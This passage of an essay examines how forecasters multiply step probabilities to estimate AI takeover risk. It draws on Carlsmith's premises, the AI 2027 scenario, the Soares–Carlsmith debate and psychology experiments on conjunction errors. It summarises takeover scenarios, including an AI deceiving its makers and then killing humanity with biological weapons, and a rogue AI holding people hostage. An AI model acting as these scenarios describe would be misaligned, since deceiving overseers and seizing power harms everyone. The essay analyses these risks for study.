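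Skilled forecasters do use the method. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, recalled in the discussion of a Facebook post by Kaufman that the top forecasters used it "all the time". In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft report, another forecaster said it helps with geopolitical questions because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and asking what has to happen first lowers their estimates. That forecaster remembered using four steps at most. These are recollections, and neither person compared forecasts made with and without the method. Tournament forecasters also get scores, so they can find out whether the probabilities they get by multiplying are too low. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises had no such feedback to help them decide whether to trust their product or their much higher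 direct estimate.

Another reply is Carlsmith's warning about claims that nobody splits into steps. If someone puts AI takeover at 30% without listing what has to happen first, their argument still depends on all of those things happening.

The chain rule is true for any number of steps, so an estimate can't be wrong merely because it has stages. Several commenters therefore disliked the word "fallacy", which lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises everyone else to avoid it. That advice goes well beyond what his charges support. Each charge describes a way of getting the inputs wrong, or of mistaking the probability of one route for the probability of the outcome. A critic who uses one should be able to point to a probability that is too low, or to a route that the list leaves out.

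### Steps that share a cause

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post by aront, defends part of Yudkowsky's complaint. It argues that multiplying stages does tend to give low answers, mainly because the steps are more correlated than people expect. In aront's view, alternative routes matter less, because most ways of reaching the conclusion of an argument like Carlsmith's would make nearly all its premises true anyway.

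A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are two views of how the world works, and each is equally likely to be right. On one view, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. On the other, each has a 10% chance. Taken by itself, every step has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Six of these multiply to 1.6%, the same sum as Silver's. The true answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.266

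or 26.6%, about 17 times as much. Each step that happens is evidence for the 90% view, so the later steps become more likely:

| Step | Chance that the 90% view is right, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Product so far | Product with every step at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% | 12.5% |
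| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 32.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 90% | 26.6% | 1.6% |

The multiplication is correct in both of the last two columns. The final column is wrong because the second step stays at 50% when it should be 82%, and the later steps have the same error. Correlation can also be negative. If success at one step makes the next one harder, for example by alarming an opponent, then leaving every step at 50% gives too high an answer.

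People can miss this even when they know they should condition because, according to aront, a few general hunches lie behind many of our specific estimates. Someone who thinks the world usually changes gradually will tend to give low estimates both for alignment being hard and for AI taking over. When asked to assume that alignment turned out to be hard, this person changes that one fact but keeps the hunch, which lowers their estimate for takeover just as before.

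A second reason in aront's analysis concerns disagreement. People usually make these estimates because someone else has a more alarming view. If the first three steps go the way that person expected, that is evidence for their whole view, including the parts about steps four to six. Similarly, someone who has bet against the stock market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer, and lost each time, should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even with a good argument about Boeing. A proof sketch also suggests that *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, come to expect the next statement from a simple procedure to hold if all the earlier ones have. That result is about the long run and doesn't provide a correction for an argument with six steps.

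To test for correlation in practice, aront took the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave each premise, converted them to log-odds (a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%), and measured the correlation between each pair of premises. Positive correlations were more common than chance would easily explain, so reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give others higher probabilities too.

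This is weak evidence, and aront advises readers to put almost no trust in the significance test. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the correlations aren't independent. Soares had answered in a three-premise form, so aront had to fill in the six-premise form for him, which could have created some of the pattern. A bigger problem is that the correlations are across reviewers. They suggest that someone who is pessimistic about alignment is often pessimistic about disempowerment too, but they can't show that any single reviewer forgot to assume the earlier premises were true when estimating the later ones.

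The correlations matter to anyone who wants to combine the reviewers' views. Nine of them gave figures for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. Someone who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right should use the 11%. Nearly three-quarters of that figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave high figures for almost every premise. With these real reviewers, averaging first makes the estimate too low by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 17 in the made-up case.

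### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used more steps than Carlsmith and got a much smaller number. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they put at under $25 an hour. This is a much harder standard than Carlsmith's APS systems, and the deadline is 27 years earlier. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

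| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
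| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The paper takes the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy seriously. It accepts that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asks whether its own is fair. Sanders, a co-author, had also done well in several forecasting tournaments, so he was already familiar with the method and its dangers.

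On alternative routes, they say they kept the steps general and didn't assume any particular algorithm. On conditioning, they say many of their figures differ from their unconditional estimates. A world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world, so their 46% for that step is far higher than their unconditional estimate. They also think such a world would face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so correlation pushes some of their figures up and others down.

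That is better practice than Silver's, but two problems remain. One is that some of the steps can compensate for each other. Very efficient algorithms would need less computing power, which would reduce the cost and the number of new chip factories needed. A critic in the online discussion of the paper compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetric, the right answer is 1/2, but the method gives 1/32. The critic later withdrew part of this, because the paper's cost estimate allows for software far more efficient than the brain. The comparison still applies to the separate steps for learning speed and chip production, to the extent that better software would make them easier.

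The five derailments, which together leave only a 38% chance that nothing goes wrong, raise another problem. If the first five steps have all happened by 2043, transformative AGI has arrived and a war can no longer prevent it. Multiplying by 38% therefore makes sense only if the probabilities for those steps assume no derailments. Readers who already allowed for wars and regulation when estimating chip production, for example, would count those risks twice.

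"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" invites readers to substitute their own probabilities and says that it's difficult to get above 10%. Its ten figures give the same total as ten steps of about 58% each. But ten steps of 79% would give about 10%, and ten of 93% would give about 50%. Neither 79% nor 93% sounds extreme for a step that assumes everything before it has gone well, which is a good reason to check the total against a direct estimate.

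Some evidence about a few of the steps is available as of late 2026. AI software is far better than in 2023. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but no system yet does nearly all valuable work. On many narrow tasks, AI costs much less than $25 for each hour of human work it replaces, but no one can price a full substitute for a human worker until one exists. Sales of AI chips are growing very quickly. No war, pandemic, depression or law has halted AI development so far, but that is only weak evidence about the years up to 2043.

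If both software steps (algorithms and learning speed) were now certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to only 1.7%, because the cost step would still be at 16%. If the cost step were certain too, the total would be about 10%. But the 16% was an estimate for worlds in which the software arrives at any time up to 2043. If it arrives in the next few years, engineers will have more than a decade to make it cheaper, with AI to help them. Raising the first two figures and leaving the third at 16% is therefore the mistake that Yudkowsky described.

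### Five chances to avoid catastrophe

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger puts the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. It comes from five ways in which things could turn out well, each assuming that those above it have failed:

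| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance that catastrophe is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

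The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. In Silver's forecast, the last stages became very likely once Trump had passed the early ones. The blogger argued that AI safeguards are different because if one fails, the others still have a real chance of working. For example, even if ordinary training produces misaligned AI, researchers might still fix it, or a frightening incident might make governments act.

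Max Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that all three of Yudkowsky's charges apply. He argues that people can say they have conditioned on the earlier stages without having done it well. Harms is an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works.

The blogger's figures give some reason to agree with him. The blogger gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, and gives more sophisticated methods the same chance if ordinary training fails. But a failure of ordinary training would suggest that alignment is hard in general. As an illustration, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case each approach works 95% of the time, or hard, in which case each works 45% of the time. Ordinary training then still has a 70% chance of working. If it fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 92%, and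 the chance that the sophisticated methods work falls to 49%. This change alone raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. The blogger may have already marked the sophisticated methods down to 70% from a higher figure, but we can't tell from the review's numbers.

Harms also objects to the blogger's remark that many of the steps look uncertain if we take "the outside view" on each, judging it by how similar cases usually turn out. In his parody, humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. For a year like 2093, about which nobody knows anything, a 99% chance of survival sounds reasonable. Multiplying that chance over a hundred years leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies. Cautious-sounding numbers can therefore push the estimated risk up as easily as down, depending on whether someone has split survival or catastrophe into steps.

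The blogger's argument, though, has only five steps, compared with the parody's hundred. Over five steps, middling numbers won't make the estimate much too low unless the right numbers are extreme. Harms thinks they are close to extreme because he expects present methods to fail. In his view, training that rewards what people approve of will teach an AI to tell them what they want to hear. If he is right, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails is far too low. But that would be a mistake about alignment, which the blogger could also make in an argument with only one step.

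Harms calls the blogger more confident of safety than the average expert. A commenter under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replied that the blogger's 2.6% estimate is fairly close to the median of 5% in a large survey of AI experts. That makes the estimate less of an outlier, but experts could reach a similar total through quite different steps.

The objection about alternative routes depends partly on what the 2.6% covers. Harms mentions people using an obedient AI to do something horrific, but the blogger treats that as a separate risk and gives it 8%, three times the figure for misalignment. Two of Harms's other cases are harder to set aside. In one, nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, but a single rogue holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. In the other, people gradually lose control as they compete to keep up with AI, and no near miss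 alarms them enough to shut it down. The blogger counts no further misalignment risk once training has made AI systems broadly safe, so the estimate leaves out the lone rogue. The blogger's 60% chance of a shutdown is also too high for any future in which people lose control without an alarming incident.

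## What experiments show about steps left out and details added

Harms's last objections to the blogger's estimate were about routes to disaster that the five steps leave out. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how people treat possibilities that aren't mentioned and how added detail affects their judgment. The experiments are about marbles, cars and patients, but both sides of the AI dispute could make the same mistakes as the participants.

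### Bets on marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets, which use bags of red and white marbles:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
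| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, putting the marble back each time | 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven. Both times they chose the worse bet. The chances of winning differed by only about two percentage points each time, but other studies point the same way: people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of red on each draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust far enough from it.

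They concluded that planners are too optimistic about launching a new product, because a whole series of things has to go right, and that people underrate the danger of a nuclear reactor failing, because the failure of any essential part can cause it. AI takeover can take either form. A particular plan for seizing power is an "and" event if every stage has to work, so people judging by feel would probably overrate its likelihood. They would probably underrate the danger that at least one of many AI systems finds at least one way to escape control, which is an "or" event.

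This is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, where the answer comes out too low, because the two mistakes have different causes. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw, and the draws were independent, so multiplying would have given them the right answer. Silver did multiply, but with poor inputs. Both mistakes could have affected the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises, where the direct estimate of 1% was about five times the product, 0.2%. The 1% would be too high if they stayed too close to the probabilities of the individual premises, and the 0.2% would be too low if they didn't properly condition each premise on the earlier ones.

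### Details that make a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, because whenever the longer prediction comes true, the shorter one does too. People often judge otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known problem, participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and that she cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. A large majority thought it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller.

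*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that people commit the fallacy at rates of 80% or more for some events and very rarely for others. A causal link between the details seems to encourage it. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of a second group made the mistake.

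Motives work in a similar way. In another problem, the police are investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Among students given the possibility that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Among those given the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause or motive tends to make an outcome seem more likely when the addition explains the outcome, seems fairly likely in itself, and wouldn't have come to mind unprompted. A well-written story of AI takeover can easily meet all three conditions.

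Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of a suspension *and* a Russian invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

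The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which was rated 0.22% likely by itself and 0.36% likely with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. Students showed the same pattern, giving a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people and 3.1% to a flood that drowns that many after an earthquake in California.

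No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. On a charitable reading, the word "Poland" reminded people of a real danger that the other group had overlooked. In that case the 0.14% estimate was too low, since it should have covered every route to a break in relations, including Poland. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong.

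The same doubt applies to anyone whose estimate of AI risk goes up after reading a takeover story. They may have learned of a route they had missed, or the detail alone may have persuaded them. It would help to ask them for the probability of takeover *by any route* before and after they read the story. That probability should rise if they have learned of a new route, and it must stay above the probability they give to the story itself.

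### The car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 experiment with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The tree showed why a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree with three of the main branches missing, and they should have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems".

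| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group should have moved 39 percentage points to "all other problems" but moved only about six. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did better than the students but still moved only about 16 of 38 points.

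In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A critic who discusses only a few AI takeover routes may similarly lower readers' estimates of the total danger without refuting anything.

The right-hand column comes from other people's answers to the full tree, not from repair records. Those people may have given minor problems too much weight because the tree listed them. The groups were also small. But engineers have overlooked real ways for machines to fail. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

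### Naming the alternatives

Doctors also give too little weight to what a list leaves out. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these cover the same cases as "none of the above" on the short list. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

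Tversky and Koehler (1994) had proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory*. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a description into specific possibilities raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original description. Unpacking can remind people of a possibility they had forgotten or simply draw their attention to it.

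Attention alone seems to be enough. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 experienced doctors, and asked each doctor about only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
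| *Total* | *164%* |

The doctors can hardly have forgotten that a patient might live for five years. All four averages were also higher than the published figures. So naming a possibility doesn't always correct for having neglected it earlier, and can push the estimate above the truth.

The effect largely disappeared when there were only two definite outcomes. Some medical students gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave the same patient a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the answers for a possibility and its opposite can add up to more or less than 100%.

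These results suggest that, in arguments about AI, the choice of which possibilities to list will affect how likely an outcome seems. Splitting "AI takes over" into routes such as hacking, bribery and new weapons should make it seem more likely. Safety should also seem more likely when "we avoid catastrophe" is split into a list of ways to be saved, as the blogger did in reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail. Someone judging an AI argument could do the same by comparing a list of routes to disaster with an equally detailed list of ways to avoid it.

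### Whether splitting helps

The experiments give some support to breaking an argument into steps. People tend to overestimate the chance that all the steps happen when they judge it intuitively, so if they know the chance of each step, they should multiply those chances. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience of the separate events. The participants' estimates for the combined events then followed the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high.

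With AI, nobody knows the chance of each step, and the list of steps or routes may be incomplete. The fault tree is also a decomposition, and the shortened versions led people to neglect whatever was missing. None of these experiments tested whether people forecast one-off events better by multiplying the chances of each step or by estimating the total directly, so they don't show whether Carlsmith's method is more accurate than a single overall guess. They do suggest that someone who uses it should try to list what the "other" category contains before giving it a number. In Carlsmith's case, this means asking how a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

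### Errors in opposite directions

Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper uses the example of an expedition to show how imagination can mislead people about risk. If someone vividly describes many difficulties that the expedition can't cope with, it will seem extremely dangerous, however unlikely those difficulties are. If the real dangers are hard to think of, people may badly underestimate the risk.

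It is tempting to hope that the two errors cancel out in arguments about AI. Whether they do depends on where the danger lies. As an illustration, suppose that people treble the probability of routes they have read a vivid story about, and cut the probability of undescribed routes to a third. Both factors are close to those in the Polish question and the first group's fault tree, though nobody has measured them for AI. Now take two worlds in which the true risk of takeover is 10%:

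| | Described routes | Undescribed routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, true risk | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| World A, judged risk | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| World B, true risk | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| World B, judged risk | 18% | 1.3% | 19.3% |

In world A, people overrate the only route they can describe but still underestimate the total risk. In world B, they overestimate the total risk by nearly a factor of two. Showing that a particular takeover story is overrated therefore doesn't show that the overall risk is overrated, but a defender who points to undescribed routes still has to give some reason to think those routes account for much of the risk.

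### AI 2027 as a possible route and as a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It fills in missing steps on an unusual scale, with a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story has two endings, and whether humanity survives depends on what governments do. The authors include the blogger Scott Alexander, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave two of the highest totals among Carlsmith's reviewers. By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks.

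In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Pinker (2026) quotes the fatal ending. The AI first brings cures for most diseases and ends poverty, and later covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

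A story only needs to be possible to show that some route to extinction is coherent. Tversky and Kahneman count showing this among the proper uses of scenarios, along with stimulating the imagination. Craver would call such a story a how-possibly model.

How convincing the route is depends on its weakest step, and adding detail doesn't necessarily explain how a step works. The story would be no weaker if it said "several" weapons instead of "a dozen", or left out the date. A sceptic would want to know how anyone could make a disease that infects nearly everybody unnoticed and then kills on cue. The passage describes what such a disease does without explaining how it works, much like the filler terms that Craver describes.

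As a forecast, the story becomes less likely with every added detail. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The chance that it does so with a chemical spray in mid-2030 must be a small fraction of that. If 2030 passes without a chemical spray, that alone will be only weak evidence against the broader danger. The story's popularity isn't evidence for that danger. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, because people then find it easier to imagine and remember.

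The year in the title is also easy to misread. Pinker quotes the authors as saying that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives these chances of AI becoming superintelligent:

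| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 47% |

If no later year gets more than a few per cent, the mode is 2027. The median is 2030, and there is a 79% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by the end of 2027. So the authors could call 2027 their most likely year and still expect it to pass without superintelligence. Pinker noted in November 2026 that 2027 was only about six weeks away, but in the story, AI becomes superintelligent that year and the killing comes in 2030.

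### The curve behind the dates

The story came with research supplements and computer code. One supplement forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. It uses two methods, the simpler of which extends a trend in "time horizons". The authors preferred the other method, but the simpler one shows clearly how a date can depend on an assumption that few readers will notice.

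An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. In the forecast, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first doubles after 4.5 months. Every later doubling also takes 4.5 months on the exponential curve, while on the "superexponential" curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each curve a probability of roughly 40%.

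They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years and another forecaster chose a month and a half. Starting from April 2025, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the central figures give these dates:

| | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Superexponential | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2028 |

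The forecasters arrived at different dates from these because they added a few months for costs to fall and assumed that AI would speed up its own development. But the table shows how much the shape of the curve matters. The disagreement about the horizon moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve, even though one horizon is 80 times as long as the other.

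The reason is that the shrinking doubling times have a finite sum:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon, whatever the starting point or target. A Reddit user tested this by running the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

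A curve that reaches infinity can still be a reasonable approximation for a few years, and the model stops using it once the horizon is long enough. Critics therefore asked why anyone should expect this particular curve. The authors argued that tasks become easier to extend as they get longer, since going from week-long to year-long tasks might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. Critics replied that AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. The authors also pointed to METR's finding that the doubling time was 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with 7 months over the whole period since 2019. That finding rests on few data points, and METR said the speedup might be a one-off.

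Another argument for expecting acceleration was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. This would count against acceleration, because a shrinking delay makes released models seem to improve faster than the underlying technology does. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Critics also objected that the original code treated the starting horizon and the 10% reduction as exactly known, although the reduction has a very large effect on the result. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but disagreed about method. In June 2025 he released an updated model that allows for uncertainty about the 10% reduction. This is an improvement, but there is still little evidence for choosing such a curve at all.

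As of December 2026, the most important dates in the story have not arrived, but the curves can be compared with progress so far. Twenty months after April 2025, the exponential curve gives an 80% time horizon of about 5 hours, and the superexponential curve gives about 12 hours. METR's older doubling time of 7 months would give less than 2 hours. AI agents now often finish day-long programming tasks, so progress has been much faster than the older trend implied, as forecast. But "often" is a looser standard than 80% on a fixed set of tasks, so we can't tell which of the two curves is closer to the truth. Progress in programming is also weak evidence about the later chapters, in which an AI has to deceive its makers and overpower everyone else.

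## Arguments in which many routes lead to the same outcome

*AI 2027* describes one way AI could defeat humanity, and Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one argument. Many of the people who worry most about AI don't rely on any particular route. They think that most routes from here end in catastrophe, and that humanity has to do many difficult things to avoid it. If they are right, a gap in one takeover story matters little, and the gaps in our plans for reaching safety are more worrying.

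Soares argued in 2022 that humanity will survive only if more than a dozen things go right, and he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He complained that people took him to be predicting something improbable, as if catastrophe were the outcome that required so much to go a particular way. On his list, a leading developer must know of some way to use its AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with theirs, and must have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every fatal problem in alignment early enough to solve it. The developer must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must keep its technology from leaking.

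Multiplying a dozen middling probabilities would make survival look almost impossible, which would be the multiple-stage fallacy with the sides swapped. Soares anticipated this objection. He accepts that a civilisation competent enough to meet one requirement would probably meet others, and that a very good technical solution could make up for poor coordination. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten requirements. Otherwise it has a 30% chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all ten is

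0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or 6%. Nearly all of this comes from the competent world, so the answer depends much more on the 10% than on the number of requirements. Soares cites the American government's handling of COVID-19 as evidence of incompetence. A reader who thinks better of humanity can accept most of his list and still reject his conclusion.

One reader objected that the list leaves out the premise that an early misaligned AI would defeat us if it tried. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a disjunctive argument for part of this premise. An AI that can do general scientific and engineering work might have an advantage in speed or mathematical ability, for example, and MIRI thinks that many such advantages would each be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. But outperforming humans at science is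 not the same as defeating them, so part of the premise still needs an argument.

### Which outcome is the default

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that the form of Carlsmith's argument largely determines its answer. Yudkowsky had criticised the habit of choosing middling probabilities. With that habit, *n* premises at about 50% each multiply to roughly 1/2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares adds that restating the argument as a list of ways to be safe, as Carlsmith did in the appendix, doesn't help, because the same habit then gives a probability of safety of 63/64 for six ways or 7/8 for three.

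Calling an argument conjunctive or disjunctive doesn't change the probability of its conclusion, because the two forms are logically equivalent. If catastrophe happens exactly when four safeguards all fail, then humanity is safe exactly when at least one of them works. If each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance of failing, it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

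Soares therefore suggests comparing Carlsmith's argument with one in which *survival* requires several things at once. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own numbers, he says), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Like Harms's parody, the example shows that cautious-sounding figures can also raise the estimated risk.

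Carlsmith replied that the example depends on whether humanity really needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. The effect of this reply is easy to calculate if we assume that humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold:

| Chance of survival if at least one condition is missing | Overall chance of survival |
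|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 90% | 92% |

The left-hand column is what tends to happen by default, when humanity doesn't get everything right. Soares's example sets it to zero without giving a reason, and that choice matters more than any of the three probabilities he gives.

Carlsmith also thinks that some arguments are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any shared cause a separate premise. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but he thinks survival is the outcome with many requirements. Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside the six premises account for more than half of the risk.

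Neither of them can settle this by counting steps. Soares put his own probabilities on Carlsmith's three-premise version (85%, 95% and 95%) and got 77%. His quick guesses for the six-premise version gave 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he, too, had given the later steps probabilities that weren't extreme enough.

Their disagreement about warnings is more informative. Carlsmith expects that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments would react with research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares describes the pandemic as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and says society was about to waste it. He also thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that last point and considered making the premises about damage and disempowerment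 more strongly correlated. Evidence about how AI failures grow, and how governments respond to them, would therefore help show which outcome is the default.

### Lifland's question about reaching safety

Lifland made a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's report. Players of strategy board games often look for positions from which they would probably win. Lifland thinks we should similarly ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe would stay very unlikely, rather than how likely catastrophe is. For example, the leading developers might agree to slow down, use weaker AI systems to watch for dangerous ones, and spend the extra time on alignment research.

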